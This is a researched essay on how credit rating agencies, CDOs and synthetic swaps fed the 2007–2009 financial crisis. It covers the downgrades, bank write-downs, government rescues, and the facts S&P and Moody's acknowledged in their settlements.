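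Annual subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it accounted for 22 percent of all new mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission argued that without CDO buyers, lenders would have sold fewer mortgages and had less reason to push so hard to make them. This is plausible, but Cordell and his co-authors caution that it is hard to show that CDO demand caused worse lending. Rajan and his co-authors found unexpected defaults beginning with loans from 2001, when annual ABS CDO issuance was less than a tenth of its 2006 level. The CDO boom therefore cannot have started the decline in lending standards, though it may well have sped it up.

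### More bets on the same bonds

By 2005, CDO managers wanted more BBB bonds than existed, and credit default swaps met the extra demand. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular premium and the other promises to cover any losses on a named bond, which neither side needs to own. A synthetic CDO collects premiums on dozens of these swaps and passes the money to its investors, who bear the losses if the bonds fail. To investors it looks much like an ordinary CDO, but a bank can assemble one without buying any mortgage bonds.

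Dealers standardised swaps on mortgage bonds in mid-2005, and in January 2006 they launched the ABX, a set of indices that tracked the price of these swaps. Swaps made up 13 percent of new ABS CDOs in the first half of 2005 and 48 percent in the second half of 2006. Over the whole period, CDOs held or referred to 5,496 BBB subprime bonds 36,901 times, and $64 billion of these bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets. One synthetic CDO, Goldman Sachs's Abacus 2007-AC1, referred to 90 bonds for $22.2 million each, or $2 billion in all, although the bonds had originally been worth $1.24 billion.

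Swaps do not finance houses, and every dollar one side loses goes to the other, so in principle they could have left the financial system as a whole no poorer. But the buyers of protection were often hedge funds betting against housing, and the sellers, through synthetic CDOs, were largely banks and insurers whose failure would hurt everyone else. Swaps also allowed the total losses on a bad bond to exceed its face value.

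Hedge funds also weakened one of the market's own checks. Traditionally, the owner of the equity tranche had the most reason to watch the quality of the pool. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission surveyed hedge funds and found that, late in the boom, funds that were also betting against other tranches bought more than half of new CDO equity. These funds stood to make money if the CDO performed and more if the market crashed.

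### Prices that followed the grade

Buyers might still have protected themselves by demanding higher yields on weaker bonds. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) tested this by comparing prices with ratings after controlling for many features of the bonds and their loans. Ratings were still closely related to prices, but the part of a rating that those features did not explain was much worse at predicting defaults. Investors were therefore paying for differences in grade that were poor guides to risk. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, but work by Manuel Adelino, which Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite, points the same way. It found that yields helped predict which lower-rated bonds agencies would downgrade, but not which AAA bonds, and most of the money was in AAA bonds.

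Coval and colleagues identified a further problem, which would have existed even if every rating had been right. A rating reflects how much an investor should expect to lose, but not the economic conditions in which the losses would come. Compare two kinds of bond that each have a 1 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. Bonds of the first kind default independently of each other and of the economy, so an investor with 100 of them will lose about one and almost never more than five. Bonds of the second kind default only in a depression that has a 1 percent chance of happening. An investor with 100 of those will usually lose nothing, but in the depression will lose everything, just as jobs and other investments are disappearing too. Both kinds should get the same rating, but the second should pay a much higher yield.

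Pooling many loans averages out the misfortunes of individual borrowers, so the main remaining risk is that many of them get into trouble together. Subordination absorbs losses short of that, so investors in senior tranches have in effect sold insurance against an economic catastrophe. Coval and colleagues argue that buyers compared these tranches with ordinary corporate bonds of the same grade, saw a slightly better yield, and didn't notice that they were charging too little for the insurance.

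They tested the idea on tranches of the CDX, an index of swaps on investment-grade companies. They used the prices of five-year stock market options, which reflect what investors charge for protection in bad times, to calculate what each tranche should have paid. The tranche covering losses between 10 and 15 percent of the pool paid about a fifth of the extra yield it should have, and the tranche covering 15 to 30 percent paid about a third.

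That summary comes from the work's main critics, Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang. In *On the Relative Pricing of Long-Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations* (2012), they object that Coval and colleagues fitted their model only to the cost of five-year protection and let companies default only at the end of the five years. Investors also paid noticeable amounts for protection over shorter periods, which implies that they expected some companies to fail suddenly and for reasons specific to them. When the model includes such failures, less of the total risk comes from the economy as a whole, so fewer losses reach the senior tranches and their prices before the crisis look about right. The critics also found it odd that hedge funds and investment banks that traded both options and CDX tranches would have missed such a large mistake.

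This is a strong objection for corporate tranches, but it has less force for the mortgage CDOs that failed. A company can collapse because of a fraud or a failed product, but a BBB mortgage bond rests on thousands of loans, so little of its risk comes from the bad luck of individual borrowers. The buyers were also different, since many of them depended on the grade. And the critics showed only that senior tranches were priced in line with stock options. Both could have been too cheap as protection against a disaster. The critics' model could match senior prices during the crisis only by adding the possibility of a catastrophic crash, which the options on the market were not extreme enough to reveal.

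### Who held the risk by mid-2007

Much of the risk ended up with the firms that had created the CDOs. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and Morgan Stanley kept many of the "super-senior" tranches, which rank above the other AAA bonds. According to HousingWire's *Merrill hid $30.4 billion mortgage securities*, Merrill had $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities on its books as the crisis approached, and the figure startled its chief executive, Stanley O'Neal.

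The capital rules made this attractive. Under the 2001 rule, a bank that owned $1 billion of BBB mortgage bonds needed $80 million of capital. If it put the bonds into a CDO, kept $800 million of AAA tranches and sold the rest, it needed $12.8 million. The bank still bore the risk of a severe housing slump, but with about a sixth of the capital. Securities firms such as Merrill came under the SEC's rules, which also favoured highly rated bonds. The commission concluded that Merrill, Citigroup and the insurer AIG created some of the highest leverage in the system by holding top-rated CDO tranches with little or no capital behind them.

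The banks kept the tranches, which suggests that they believed the ratings. After adjusting for differences between deals, Cordell and his co-authors found that the CDOs from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS performed worst. All four firms also lost heavily on CDOs. A firm that knew its products were bad would have sold them. But the bankers who built the deals earned bonuses based on volume, so they had little reason to check the ratings, whatever they believed.

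Other AAA tranches went into the off-balance-sheet vehicles that the July 2004 rule had freed from capital requirements. These vehicles funded their holdings with commercial paper that they had to keep renewing. European institutions were also major buyers of AAA CDO bonds, according to Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, often because their capital requirements depended on the rating.

AIG's exposure came instead from selling swaps on senior CDO tranches. It promised to cover any losses in return for a premium, so the buyers seemed to have almost no risk. In a national housing slump, AIG would likely have to pay on all these promises at once. It began to cut back this business around when house prices peaked, but the banks kept making CDOs and held more of the senior tranches themselves.

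After 2004, bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA directly guaranteed a much smaller share of subprime deals. But the 528 CDOs that Faltin-Traeger and Mayer studied, all from 2005 to 2007, carried insurance from one of the two firms. These guarantees on the AAA tranches exposed the insurers to subprime mortgages again, through bonds whose quality they had once checked loan by loan.

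## Ignored warnings, then mass downgrades, 2005 to 2009

People had been warning about the mortgage market for years before the ratings changed. Moody's began publishing warnings about looser lending in July 2003. In September 2005, S&P published a commentary on the housing boom titled "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" Reports of suspected mortgage fraud to the federal authorities rose from about 6,800 in 2002 to 36,800 in 2006. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a two-year inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, sets these warnings beside the agencies' internal emails. In one from September 2006, an S&P employee wrote that the head of the team monitoring mortgage bonds was seeing losses on individual loans as high as the low 50 percent range. The employee added that he would have loved to publish the data, but that it was perhaps "too much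 of a powder keg".

Staff who worried about the housing market could still trust the ratings. In the same month as its commentary on the boom, S&P published a simulation of a housing decline in which only the lowest-rated mortgage deals defaulted. Neither S&P nor Moody's verified the loan data it received or allowed for fraud in its models. In late 2007, Fitch reviewed 45 subprime loan files, chosen because they were likely to be bad, and found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one.

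Several things might have corrected the ratings sooner, including rising defaults, a stricter competitor, sceptical buyers, the agencies' reviews of old deals and investors betting against the bonds.

### Defaults came late

Rising house prices hid bad loans. Suppose a family borrows $200,000 against a $210,000 house, at a low introductory rate that jumps after two years to one the family can't afford. If the house gains 15 percent in that time, it is worth $241,500, and another lender will readily refinance the loan. The first lender then records a subprime loan repaid in full. If prices stay flat, few lenders will refinance a loan worth 95 percent of the house, and the family defaults.

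Most subprime borrowers with adjustable rates refinanced before their rates rose, according to Douglas Lucas's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023). Lucas worked at Moody's before and after the crisis and was a CDO analyst at UBS during it. He cites a February 2007 forecast by JP Morgan analysts, who examined 40 recent subprime bonds rated BBB-. They expected 20 to default if house prices stayed flat that year, and 36 if prices fell by 3 percent. By September, the latest index of prices in 20 American cities was down 6.2 percent from a year earlier.

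Nearly 10 percent of subprime loans were delinquent in January 2007, up from about 6 percent a year earlier. Because defaults had been slow to appear, it makes sense that an investor who looked only at payment records felt safe. The agencies had less excuse because they had the loan files. Rajan and his co-authors found that a standard default model was already underpredicting defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while house prices were still rising.

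### Competitors and buyers

An agency that tightened its criteria when its competitors didn't could expect to lose deals. In August 2004, S&P managers arranged a meeting to discuss changing their criteria for real estate CDOs because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's group that rated subprime CDOs, testified that managers had to justify a drop of even a few percentage points in market share, and that they understood they could lose their jobs over one. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, someone at the company still asked in an internal email whether to be concerned that its share of new CDO deals had slipped to 94 percent, from more than 98.

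But the agencies could tighten their standards when they moved together. In mid-2006, S&P decided that investment-grade subprime bonds needed 40 percent more protection against losses, and Moody's settled on a 30 percent increase around the same time. The AAA bonds gained little of this protection, since average subordination below AAA barely changed between 2006 and 2007 in the subprime deals that Ashcraft and colleagues studied. Fear of losing business also can't fully explain why the agencies left old ratings unchanged, because the banks had already paid for them.

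Rules that limited some institutions to highly rated bonds made buyers less useful as a check. These investors could still act on their doubts, despite frequent claims that they could not. The rules stopped a pension fund from buying a BB bond but never forced it to buy a AAA mortgage bond it distrusted. But by staying away, the fund would have given up some yield, and its manager would have looked worse than competitors while the boom lasted. Regulated investors also had reasons to dislike downgrades of bonds they already owned. Lucas quotes a 1995 speech in which the head of Moody's rating practice warned, much as Partnoy did, that issuers were now paying for a licence rather than for credibility with investors.

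### Old deals, old models

The stricter models the agencies introduced in 2006 applied only to new deals. Moody's and S&P were under contract to monitor every bond they rated, and they charged issuers annual fees for it. Yet S&P announced in June 2006 that its new subprime model would not lead to wholesale changes to existing ratings. A bond issued that May and one issued that August could therefore be backed by identical loans and carry the same rating, but have quite different amounts of protection against losses.

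Both agencies told Senate investigators that a pool's actual payment record predicts its losses better than a model does. This is a fair argument for a five-year-old pool, but many of these pools were less than a year old and had done well in conditions that were about to end. In an October 2005 email, an S&P manager listed other reasons: a shortage of staff, a lack of suitable models for old deals, and the disruption that mass rating changes would cause in the market. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed in interviews that resources and disruption were the real reasons.

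S&P's CDO group had the same argument over a new version of its model. The group seemed ready to release the model in the summer of 2005 but took more than a year to put it into use, partly because it couldn't settle what to do about the CDOs it had already rated. In November 2005, a Morgan Stanley banker complained that his lawyers would not let him send investors anything with an S&P rating until the agency decided.

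Banks tried to get deals rated under the old standards as the agencies adopted new ones. In an email, a CDO trader passed on a theory that deals from late June 2006 were "crammed with bad stuff" to get in before S&P's revisions. In May 2007, Morgan Stanley sent Moody's a list of unfinished deals and thanked it for being willing to rate them under the old method.

The teams that monitored old ratings were also small. Moody's had about 26 people watching more than 13,000 CDO securities in 2007. At S&P, Ernestine Warner's team was responsible for 5,900 mortgage deals by the spring of 2006, and almost half of her staff also helped to rate new ones. In February 2007, she wrote that a colleague doubted the mortgage ratings would hold through the year, and that her group lacked the resources even for its current work, though she later told the investigators that she had had enough resources. The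 team also worked under informal limits. According to an S&P executive, it could downgrade a bond only after the bond had suffered actual losses, preferably by no more than three notches at a time, and it left the senior bonds alone if they still passed a cash-flow test.

### Two sets of figures for the same deal

The monitoring teams sometimes had better numbers than their colleagues who rated the deals. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang compared the figures that two teams at one agency produced for the same 355 CDOs, issued between 2002 and 2007. One team dealt with the banks and gave the original rating. The other took over surveillance and reported within 180 days. Both used the same model, so any difference had to come from their inputs. The paper does not name the agency, but the measures it describes are S&P's.

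The surveillance team was more pessimistic. It judged the bonds in the pool to be at least one notch worse in 36.8 percent of the CDOs and at least one notch better in 9.9 percent. Its estimate of how strongly the bonds would default together was about 15 percent higher on average. These differences raised the scenario default rate that a AAA tranche has to survive by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 32.5 percent in the original reports.

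That is a small change, but many deals had little margin. A tranche that can withstand defaults on 33 percent of its pool passes the AAA test if the requirement is 32.5 percent and fails if it is 34.1 percent. Griffin and Tang compared the surveillance team's requirement with each tranche's original breaking point and found that 19.7 percent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed. The true share would be higher if the breaking points had also fallen since launch.

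The gap also appeared in CDOs that were complete, or nearly so, when S&P first rated them, so it didn't arise only because managers often bought some of the assets after the rating. Differences were already large before 2007, so the gap wasn't only a reaction to that year's bad news either. The gap in correlations was about zero in the early years and widened from 2005 to 2007, the same years in which Ashcraft and his colleagues found standards falling.

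None of the failing tranches had been downgraded before the first surveillance report, so they were still rated AAA when S&P's own figures no longer supported that rating. This does not show how long S&P then took to act on each one.

The surveillance figures also predicted later downgrades, though the effect was modest. A one-unit increase in the correlation measure roughly doubled the odds of a deeper downgrade, but the average increase was only 0.116, which raised the odds by about 9 percent. Being an ABS CDO multiplied the odds by about 19. Optimistic inputs made some deals worse, but holding mortgage bonds mattered far more.

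### Betting against the bonds

An investor who thinks a company is overvalued can sell its shares short, and the selling lowers the price. Investors had no convenient way to bet against subprime bonds until dealers standardised swaps on them in 2005 and launched the ABX in January 2006. Each ABX index tracked swaps on 20 bonds with the same grade, taken from 20 recent deals. A buyer of protection paid an upfront sum that changed with the market, so for the first time anyone could look up a daily price for the risk of BBB subprime bonds.

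The index price did not move much at first, and its first drops were partly a response to the rating agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission dates the first warning drop to November 2006, after Moody's and S&P put some bonds from one lender, Fremont, on watch for a downgrade. The index fell again in December, when the subprime lenders Ownit and Sebring closed.

While the CDO market was healthy, swaps also had a perverse effect, because the more people bet against housing, the more AAA bonds the banks could create. A hedge fund that wanted protection on $100 million of BBB bonds needed somebody to sell it. Normally, more demand for protection would have raised its price until further bets became unattractive, and other investors would have seen the increase as a warning. But synthetic CDOs supplied the sellers, and because their investors looked at the AAA grade and accepted low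 yields, protection stayed cheap.

Sometimes the bank itself wanted to bet against the CDO it was selling. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' press release *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) describes a Goldman Sachs CDO called Hudson. Goldman told investors that its interests were "aligned" with theirs, but it held the entire opposite side of the deal. The index price was an imperfect signal too, because the investigators found that in May 2007 Goldman tried, without success, to push down the price of protection in order to buy more.

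### The downgrades

Twenty-two subprime lenders had closed by late February 2007. The agencies were already cutting ratings, but gradually: S&P downgraded 739 RMBS in the first six months of the year, and Moody's about 480. Both were also still rating new RMBS, and the pace rose just before the mass downgrades. S&P issued over 1,500 RMBS ratings in the first week of July, almost as many as in an average month that spring. The investigators suspected a rush to collect fees, but their only evidence was the timing.

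| Date | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2007 | S&P | Put 612 subprime RMBS, originally worth $7.35 billion, on watch, and downgraded 498 of them two days later |
| 10 July 2007 | Moody's | Downgraded 399 subprime RMBS, originally worth about $5.2 billion |
| October 2007 | Moody's | Downgraded more than 270 CDO securities, originally worth $10 billion |
| December 2007 | Moody's | Downgraded another $14 billion of CDOs and put $105 billion on watch |
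| 30 January 2008 | S&P | Downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 subprime RMBS ($270.1 billion) and over 1,900 CDO securities ($263.9 billion) |

The first downgrades involved little money. The 612 bonds on S&P's list averaged about $12 million each, so they were mostly thin slices from the lower part of their deals. Together they came to less than 2 percent of the subprime bonds that banks issued in 2006 alone. But the downgrades had a much larger effect because the agencies had based their ratings of ABS CDOs on the ratings of these bonds, so downgrading the bonds could lower a CDO's AAA tranche by many notches at once.

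Some CDOs were downgraded within months of being rated. In August 2007, Kolchinsky told his superiors that Moody's was already putting CDOs it had rated that spring on watch for a downgrade, and that it could not keep rating new ones the same way. In April, Moody's and S&P had given AAA grades to three tranches of a $1.5 billion CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. Six months later, most of its tranches were junk, and in 2008 the AAA tranches became worthless. Moody's gave AAA grades to another CDO, Delphinus 2007-1, in July, around the time of the first mass downgrades, and S&P did so in August, after them. Delphinus's AAA tranches were junk by the end of 2008.

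By February 2010, 93 percent of the AAA subprime bonds issued in 2006 had fallen below investment grade, according to data in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The share was 53 percent for bonds from 2005 and 11 percent for those from 2004. (A cut to junk is a forecast of losses, and what the bonds eventually paid is a separate matter.)

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the July downgrades the most immediate cause of the financial crisis, and many investors did stop relying on the grades then. But borrowers were defaulting and lenders were closing months earlier, and the subcommittee itself says that mounting delinquencies and falling bond prices forced the agencies to act. The downgrades seem instead to have turned losses that were already coming into a sudden problem for everyone whose rules or contracts depended on a grade.

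### Too high with no fee at stake

Subprime issuance fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then almost to nothing. Lucas uses the two years from July 2007 to test the idea that issuers' fees caused inflated ratings. During that time S&P had practically no new subprime business to win and a damaged reputation to repair, so if fees were the whole problem, its ratings should have become accurate.

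In April 2008, Lucas's colleagues at UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in the ABX indices would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July 2008, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all of them eventually did. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade at the time. By then, upfront payments for protection on the BBB- bonds had reached 91 to 95 percent of face value, up from 41 to 62 percent a year earlier. In July 2009, S&P's forecasts of subprime losses were still lower than those of the big banks' analysts.

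One objection is that banks that resented the downgrades could have moved their corporate or credit card deals to other rating agencies. Lucas replies that a boycott would have hurt the banks, because many investors insisted on an S&P rating, and that the banks were publishing gloomy forecasts themselves. He concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, because decades of issuer-pay and ratings-based regulation had let the company make money without it.

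His evidence gives good support to the narrower claim that removing the fee does not by itself produce accurate grades, but it does not fully support his conclusion about skill. Griffin and Tang found a team inside the agency whose estimates were more accurate, and Warner's emails show that she saw the trouble coming. Unwritten limits on downgrades and too few staff would have kept grades high in 2008 even with capable analysts. S&P may also have had reasons to go slowly that were unrelated to new business, such as lawsuits and the damage each cut did to investors. Lucas judges S&P mainly against forecasts by UBS, his former employer. Those forecasts turned out well, but UBS had still lost $37.4 billion on subprime by April 2008, so having good analysts was not enough there either.

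### Why the grades fell in jumps

A bond's price can fall a little every day, but its grade changes only when an agency revises it. The agencies had grown reluctant to revise grades because so much depended on each one. Errors that might have emerged in small steps accumulated instead, and they emerged together because the deals were so similar.

Under the 2001 capital rule, downgrades raised banks' capital requirements in steps. A cut from AAA to AA- left the requirement unchanged, but a cut from AAA to A multiplied it by two and a half, to BBB by five and to BB by ten. Because the lowest rating on a traded tranche counted, a single agency's downgrade was enough to raise the requirement.

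Other investors had to sell bonds that lost their investment-grade status. A single fund that needs cash can usually find a buyer for a bond, but when an agency downgrades hundreds of similar bonds in one week, the usual buyers are bound by the same rules and are selling too. The price falls below what patient owners think the bond is worth, and every bank that values its holdings at market prices must then record a loss.

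Benmelech and Dlugosz compared these downgrades with those of ordinary companies' bonds. In 2002, after the technology bust, Moody's downgraded about 30 percent of the corporate bonds it rated, by an average of 1.8 notches each time. In 2007 it downgraded structured securities by an average of 4.7 notches. In the first nine months of 2008, AAA tranches accounted for 31 percent of its structured-security downgrades. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because a thin tranche can lose most of its value after a small rise in pool losses. But an agency that adjusted its ratings promptly would have been downgrading such bonds a year earlier, when the loans were already going bad.

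### Write-downs, runs and rescues

By Benmelech and Dlugosz's count, banks and insurers had written down $520.1 billion by February 2009. ABS CDOs accounted for $218.2 billion of that, or 42 percent, more than four times the write-downs on corporate credit. The table gives the firms with the largest ABS CDO losses, in billions of dollars, along with Goldman.

| Firm | ABS CDO write-downs | All write-downs |
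|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 34.1 | 55.4 |
| AIG | 33.2 | 66.9 |
| Merrill Lynch | 26.1 | 55.1 |
| UBS | 21.9 | 37.8 |
| Ambac | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Bank of America | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Goldman Sachs | none listed | 7.2 |
| All firms | 218.2 | 520.1 |

A write-down is an accounting estimate. In a market with few buyers, as here, it can exceed the eventual loss, but it reduces capital immediately. If a bank with $1 trillion of assets and $40 billion of capital writes down $30 billion, it has $10 billion of capital left. To restore its original ratio of capital to assets, it must either raise $30 billion from investors who have just seen it lose that much, or sell about $720 billion of its remaining $970 billion of assets.

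The off-balance-sheet vehicles that held AAA tranches relied on short-term commercial paper, which lenders had to renew every few weeks. In August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their American mortgage securities. Lenders could not easily tell which vehicles held bad bonds, so many stopped renewing paper for all of them. The market for this paper shrank by nearly a third before the end of the year, and banks had to take back assets that the vehicles could no longer fund. Citigroup took on $49 billion in December.

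Subprime market indexes kept falling. On 25 September 2008, the ABX index for BBB bonds from the second half of 2006 stood at 5.35 and the index for A bonds at 8.54, on a scale where 100 means full value.

By then the runs had reached large firms. Bear Stearns lost its short-term lenders in March 2008, and JPMorgan bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. Lehman Brothers found no buyer and filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The same day, all three agencies downgraded AIG, whose contracts required it to hand over cash if its own rating fell or if the CDOs it had insured lost value. AIG did not have enough cash, and the next day the Fed agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. A money market fund that owned Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors a full dollar per share, and savers pulled money out of similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them. In October, Congress authorised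 $700 billion, which the Treasury first used to buy shares in banks to replace some of the capital they had lost.

These measures addressed the need for cash. A bank that can borrow from the Fed does not have to sell bonds at panic prices and push down the value of the same bonds at other banks. AIG is the clearest example. In November 2008, the New York Fed financed a company that bought about $62 billion in face value of CDOs from AIG's customers, who then cancelled their swaps. This ended the demands for collateral on those contracts, and the customers, mostly large banks, received full face value. The purchases did not improve the mortgages behind the CDOs, and downgrades continued through 2009.

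It is hard to know how much worse the crisis would have been without the rescues. The closest comparison is Lehman, a large firm that the government let fail, and a run on money market funds began within a day. But this is one case in a panic already under way, and AIG's troubles came to a head the same week.

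## What investigations and loss records found, 2008 to 2018

After the rescues calmed the panic, investigators tried to find out who had known that the ratings were too high. Economists took longer to work out how much buyers of AAA bonds had lost, because they needed years of payment records.

### The official inquiries

The SEC's staff reported first, in July 2008, when three SEC offices published a summary of their examinations of the rating agencies (Better Markets, *SEC Report on Credit Rating Agencies*, 2011). Posner's *SEC issues report on credit rating agencies*, a lawyer's note on the press coverage, lists conflicts of interest, overburdened staff and an undue focus on profit, and mentions "appalling" employee emails in the footnotes.

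The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the Senate subcommittee both reported in 2011. The commission concluded that the agencies' ratings "helped the market soar" and that their downgrades "wreaked havoc across markets and firms" (quoted in Breslow, 2015, *S&P to Pay $1.38 Billion for Once Rave Ratings of Toxic Mortgages*). The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, blamed the drive for market share, pressure from banks, inaccurate models and too few staff. It added that rules requiring banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets had pushed the agencies to inflate ratings, and none of these causes was a plan to deceive anyone.

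Former employees disagreed about how far the pressure went. Mark Froeba, a lawyer who worked in Moody's CDO group from 1997 to 2007, told the commission that the company had deliberately changed its culture. *Testimony of Mark Froeba* (Froeba, 2010) dates the change to 2000, when Moody's became a separate public company and its managers began to receive its stock. He said that analysts most feared getting a rating wrong when he joined, and being blamed for losing market share by the time he left. He also testified that there was "never an explicit directive to subordinate rating quality to market share", but that managers withdrew support from any analysis that threatened market share.

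Witt, who testified on the same day, remembered his orders differently. He said he was told to get the ratings right first and maximise profit second, and that he could lose business if he could explain why Moody's was right and its competitors were wrong. He recalled that when the group that rated commercial mortgage bonds tightened its standards at the start of the crisis, its market share fell from 75 to 25 percent, and management accepted the loss. But he also confirmed one complaint about banks' influence. In late 2004 or early 2005, a Goldman Sachs banker asked him to keep Richard Michalek, a particularly thorough lawyer, off Goldman's CDOs for a year. Witt agreed because he feared that a call to his superiors might get Michalek fired.

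Timing may explain part of the difference, since Witt left the CDO group in September 2005 and Froeba stayed two years longer. Each also had a reason for his view, because Witt was defending methods he had helped to run and Moody's had laid Froeba off. When asked whether competition had led management to favour shareholders too much, Witt said he did not know.

### What S&P acknowledged

The settlements are better evidence than the testimony because the companies agreed to the facts in them. In February 2015, S&P and its parent agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The Justice Department said S&P had admitted facts showing that it misrepresented itself to investors. The parent, McGraw Hill Financial (2015), said the settlement contained no findings of violations of law. Both statements can be true because S&P agreed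 to the events but not to the government's interpretation of them.

The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on S&P, the list annexed to the settlement, begins with the model S&P used to grade CDOs. In 2004, the head of the global CDO group set out to update the model so that it would hardly affect CDOs made of junk-rated assets, where S&P's business was strong, but would raise grades by two or three notches for investment-grade deals, where S&P wanted more business. By his own account, he and a colleague pushed back against a senior analyst's changes because they expected them to reduce S&P's market share. In July 2005, an investment bank warned that S&P would lose its advantage on weaker pools under the new version, and S&P slowed the release. Senate investigators had attributed the delay partly to the problem of what to do with old ratings, and the bank's complaint was a second reason.

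On 7 February 2007, the S&P team that monitored mortgage bonds recommended a public warning on bonds from about 30 deals. Five days later, a committee that included people who rated new deals cut this to 18 bonds from 11 deals. The head of the monitoring team wrote that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were blocking downgrades to protect the business. By 27 June she was warning her team that even AAA bonds could default if a senior analyst's loss estimate was right. Between February and 10 July, S&P kept rating CDOs filled with these mortgage bonds without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected.

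S&P made two other settlements around the same time. It paid $125 million to CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, over ratings on three investment vehicles. A few weeks earlier, it had paid more than $77 million to the SEC, New York and Massachusetts over post-crisis ratings from 2011 and 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S&P settles charges tied to ratings of mortgage-backed securities* (2015).

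### What Moody's acknowledged

Moody's settled in January 2017 for nearly $864 million. It stressed that it had admitted no liability (Moody's, 2017), but in the agreement, which the New Hampshire Secretary of State has published, it "acknowledges the facts" in an annex. The most important of these is that Moody's used a looser standard for AAA ratings than the one it had published.

Moody's had a table that gave the largest expected loss allowed for each grade. Over ten years, the limit was 0.0055 percent for Aaa and 0.055 percent for Aa1, the next grade down. In April 2004, a Moody's committee allowed analysts to grade some synthetic CDOs against the geometric mean of the two limits, which is the square root of their product:

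sqrt(0.0055% × 0.055%) = 0.0174%

An Aaa tranche could now have an expected loss about three times the published limit. By 2005, Moody's had extended this looser limit to ordinary CDOs. In May 2006, it let every structured finance group choose among the published limit, the geometric mean and the ordinary average. The ordinary average allows an expected loss five and a half times the published limit.

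The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on Moody's quotes the committee's minutes, which give two reasons for the change. The analytical reason was that companies rated Aaa had defaulted more often than the Aaa limit implied, so that limit was stricter than the others. The other was that the limit had become "a serious business issue". The minutes also record that Moody's would not formally announce the change. Many of the banks that arranged CDOs knew about it, but Moody's never told the general market. In 2007, its analysts began applying extra stress when they rated CDOs made of other CDOs, because they knew that the Aaa ratings on the underlying tranches came from the looser limit.

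This is the clearest case of an agency knowingly departing from its stated method, but it changed ratings very little. When Moody's removed the geometric mean from its model in 2010, it said this made the model about half a notch stricter at the Aaa level. Other problems were larger. From 2001, the tool that set the protection for mortgage bonds below Aaa did not calculate their expected losses, although Moody's said its grades measured expected loss. In October 2007, a senior manager wrote that a first check showed these ratings were "4 notches off". This was one person's early estimate, and the agreed facts do not confirm it.

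The annex also adds to Witt's account of the 2005 change in method. He found the copula stricter than the older binomial method when both used the old correlations. But when Moody's tested its new models with its new correlations on two CDOs made of RMBS, they required less protection than the old method had. The new correlations therefore probably made the ratings more lenient. In a February 2005 email among Moody's CDO managers, one wrote that the change had apparently "made us more competitive", though S&P was still more lenient. In 2004, an analyst who had been talking to banks about the correlations for corporate bonds warned senior managers that Moody's would not get to rate any of those banks' synthetic deals unless it matched S&P's subordination.

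### Error, selection, drift and misstatement

The record contains at least four kinds of conduct, which need different remedies. One was honest error, such as Moody's guesses about correlation and models built on data that contained no national fall in house prices. Witt testified that Moody's, like almost every major participant in the market, "failed to grasp the magnitude of the housing bubble before 2007". The banks that kept AAA tranches of their own CDOs made the same mistake and put their own money at risk.

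Blind selection can happen without the seller lying or making a mistake. The evidence for it comes mostly from the loan and deal data, which show, for example, that default models failed more badly each year while average credit scores rose. The emails contain little evidence of it because it left no one with anything to confess.

Commercial pressure could also shift an agency's standards gradually. The adjustments S&P made to its model's results are statistical evidence of this. The documentary evidence includes S&P's goals for its CDO model and an October 2007 email in which Moody's chief risk officer told its chief executive that bankers constantly "pitched" the analysts. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he wrote that the bankers' arguments sometimes improved credit judgment and sometimes degraded it, and that "we 'drink the Kool-Aid'", meaning that people at Moody's had come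 to believe what their clients told them.

Knowing misstatement is the hardest to prove and the most serious. Moody's unpublished Aaa limit qualifies in the narrow sense that the company told the public one thing and did another. A committee that honestly decided a limit was too strict would have no good reason to keep quiet about the new one. S&P's CDO ratings in the spring of 2007 come close to knowing misstatement. Its managers had enough data to expect large downgrades and did not tell the people buying CDOs, though they might say they were waiting for firmer data before acting.

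Froeba described a worse case at Moody's European business, which rated CDOs made of corporate loans. When Moody's adopted a more accurate way to grade the loans, the grades came out lower than expected and its market share apparently fell. The European team then changed the table that converts each loan's grade into a number for the model, which cancelled much of the effect. In November 2007, tests on ten of these CDOs showed that the altered table made most of the ratings one and a half to two notches too high. Froeba asked a managing director if Moody's would now restore the old table, and the director replied that "Moody's has a business to run". Froeba lost his job a few weeks later. This account rests on his word, since Moody's acknowledged nothing of the kind in 2017, but the results of the ten tests could confirm or refute it.

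### Fraud by lenders and issuers

Even if no one planned the crisis, borrowers and brokers falsified loan applications, and some of the banks that sold the loans on gave investors false information. In the three fiscal years before the S&P settlement, the Justice Department brought cases against more than 2,900 people for mortgage fraud. That figure shows how common the crime was, but not how many fraudulent loans went into the bonds issued in the boom years.

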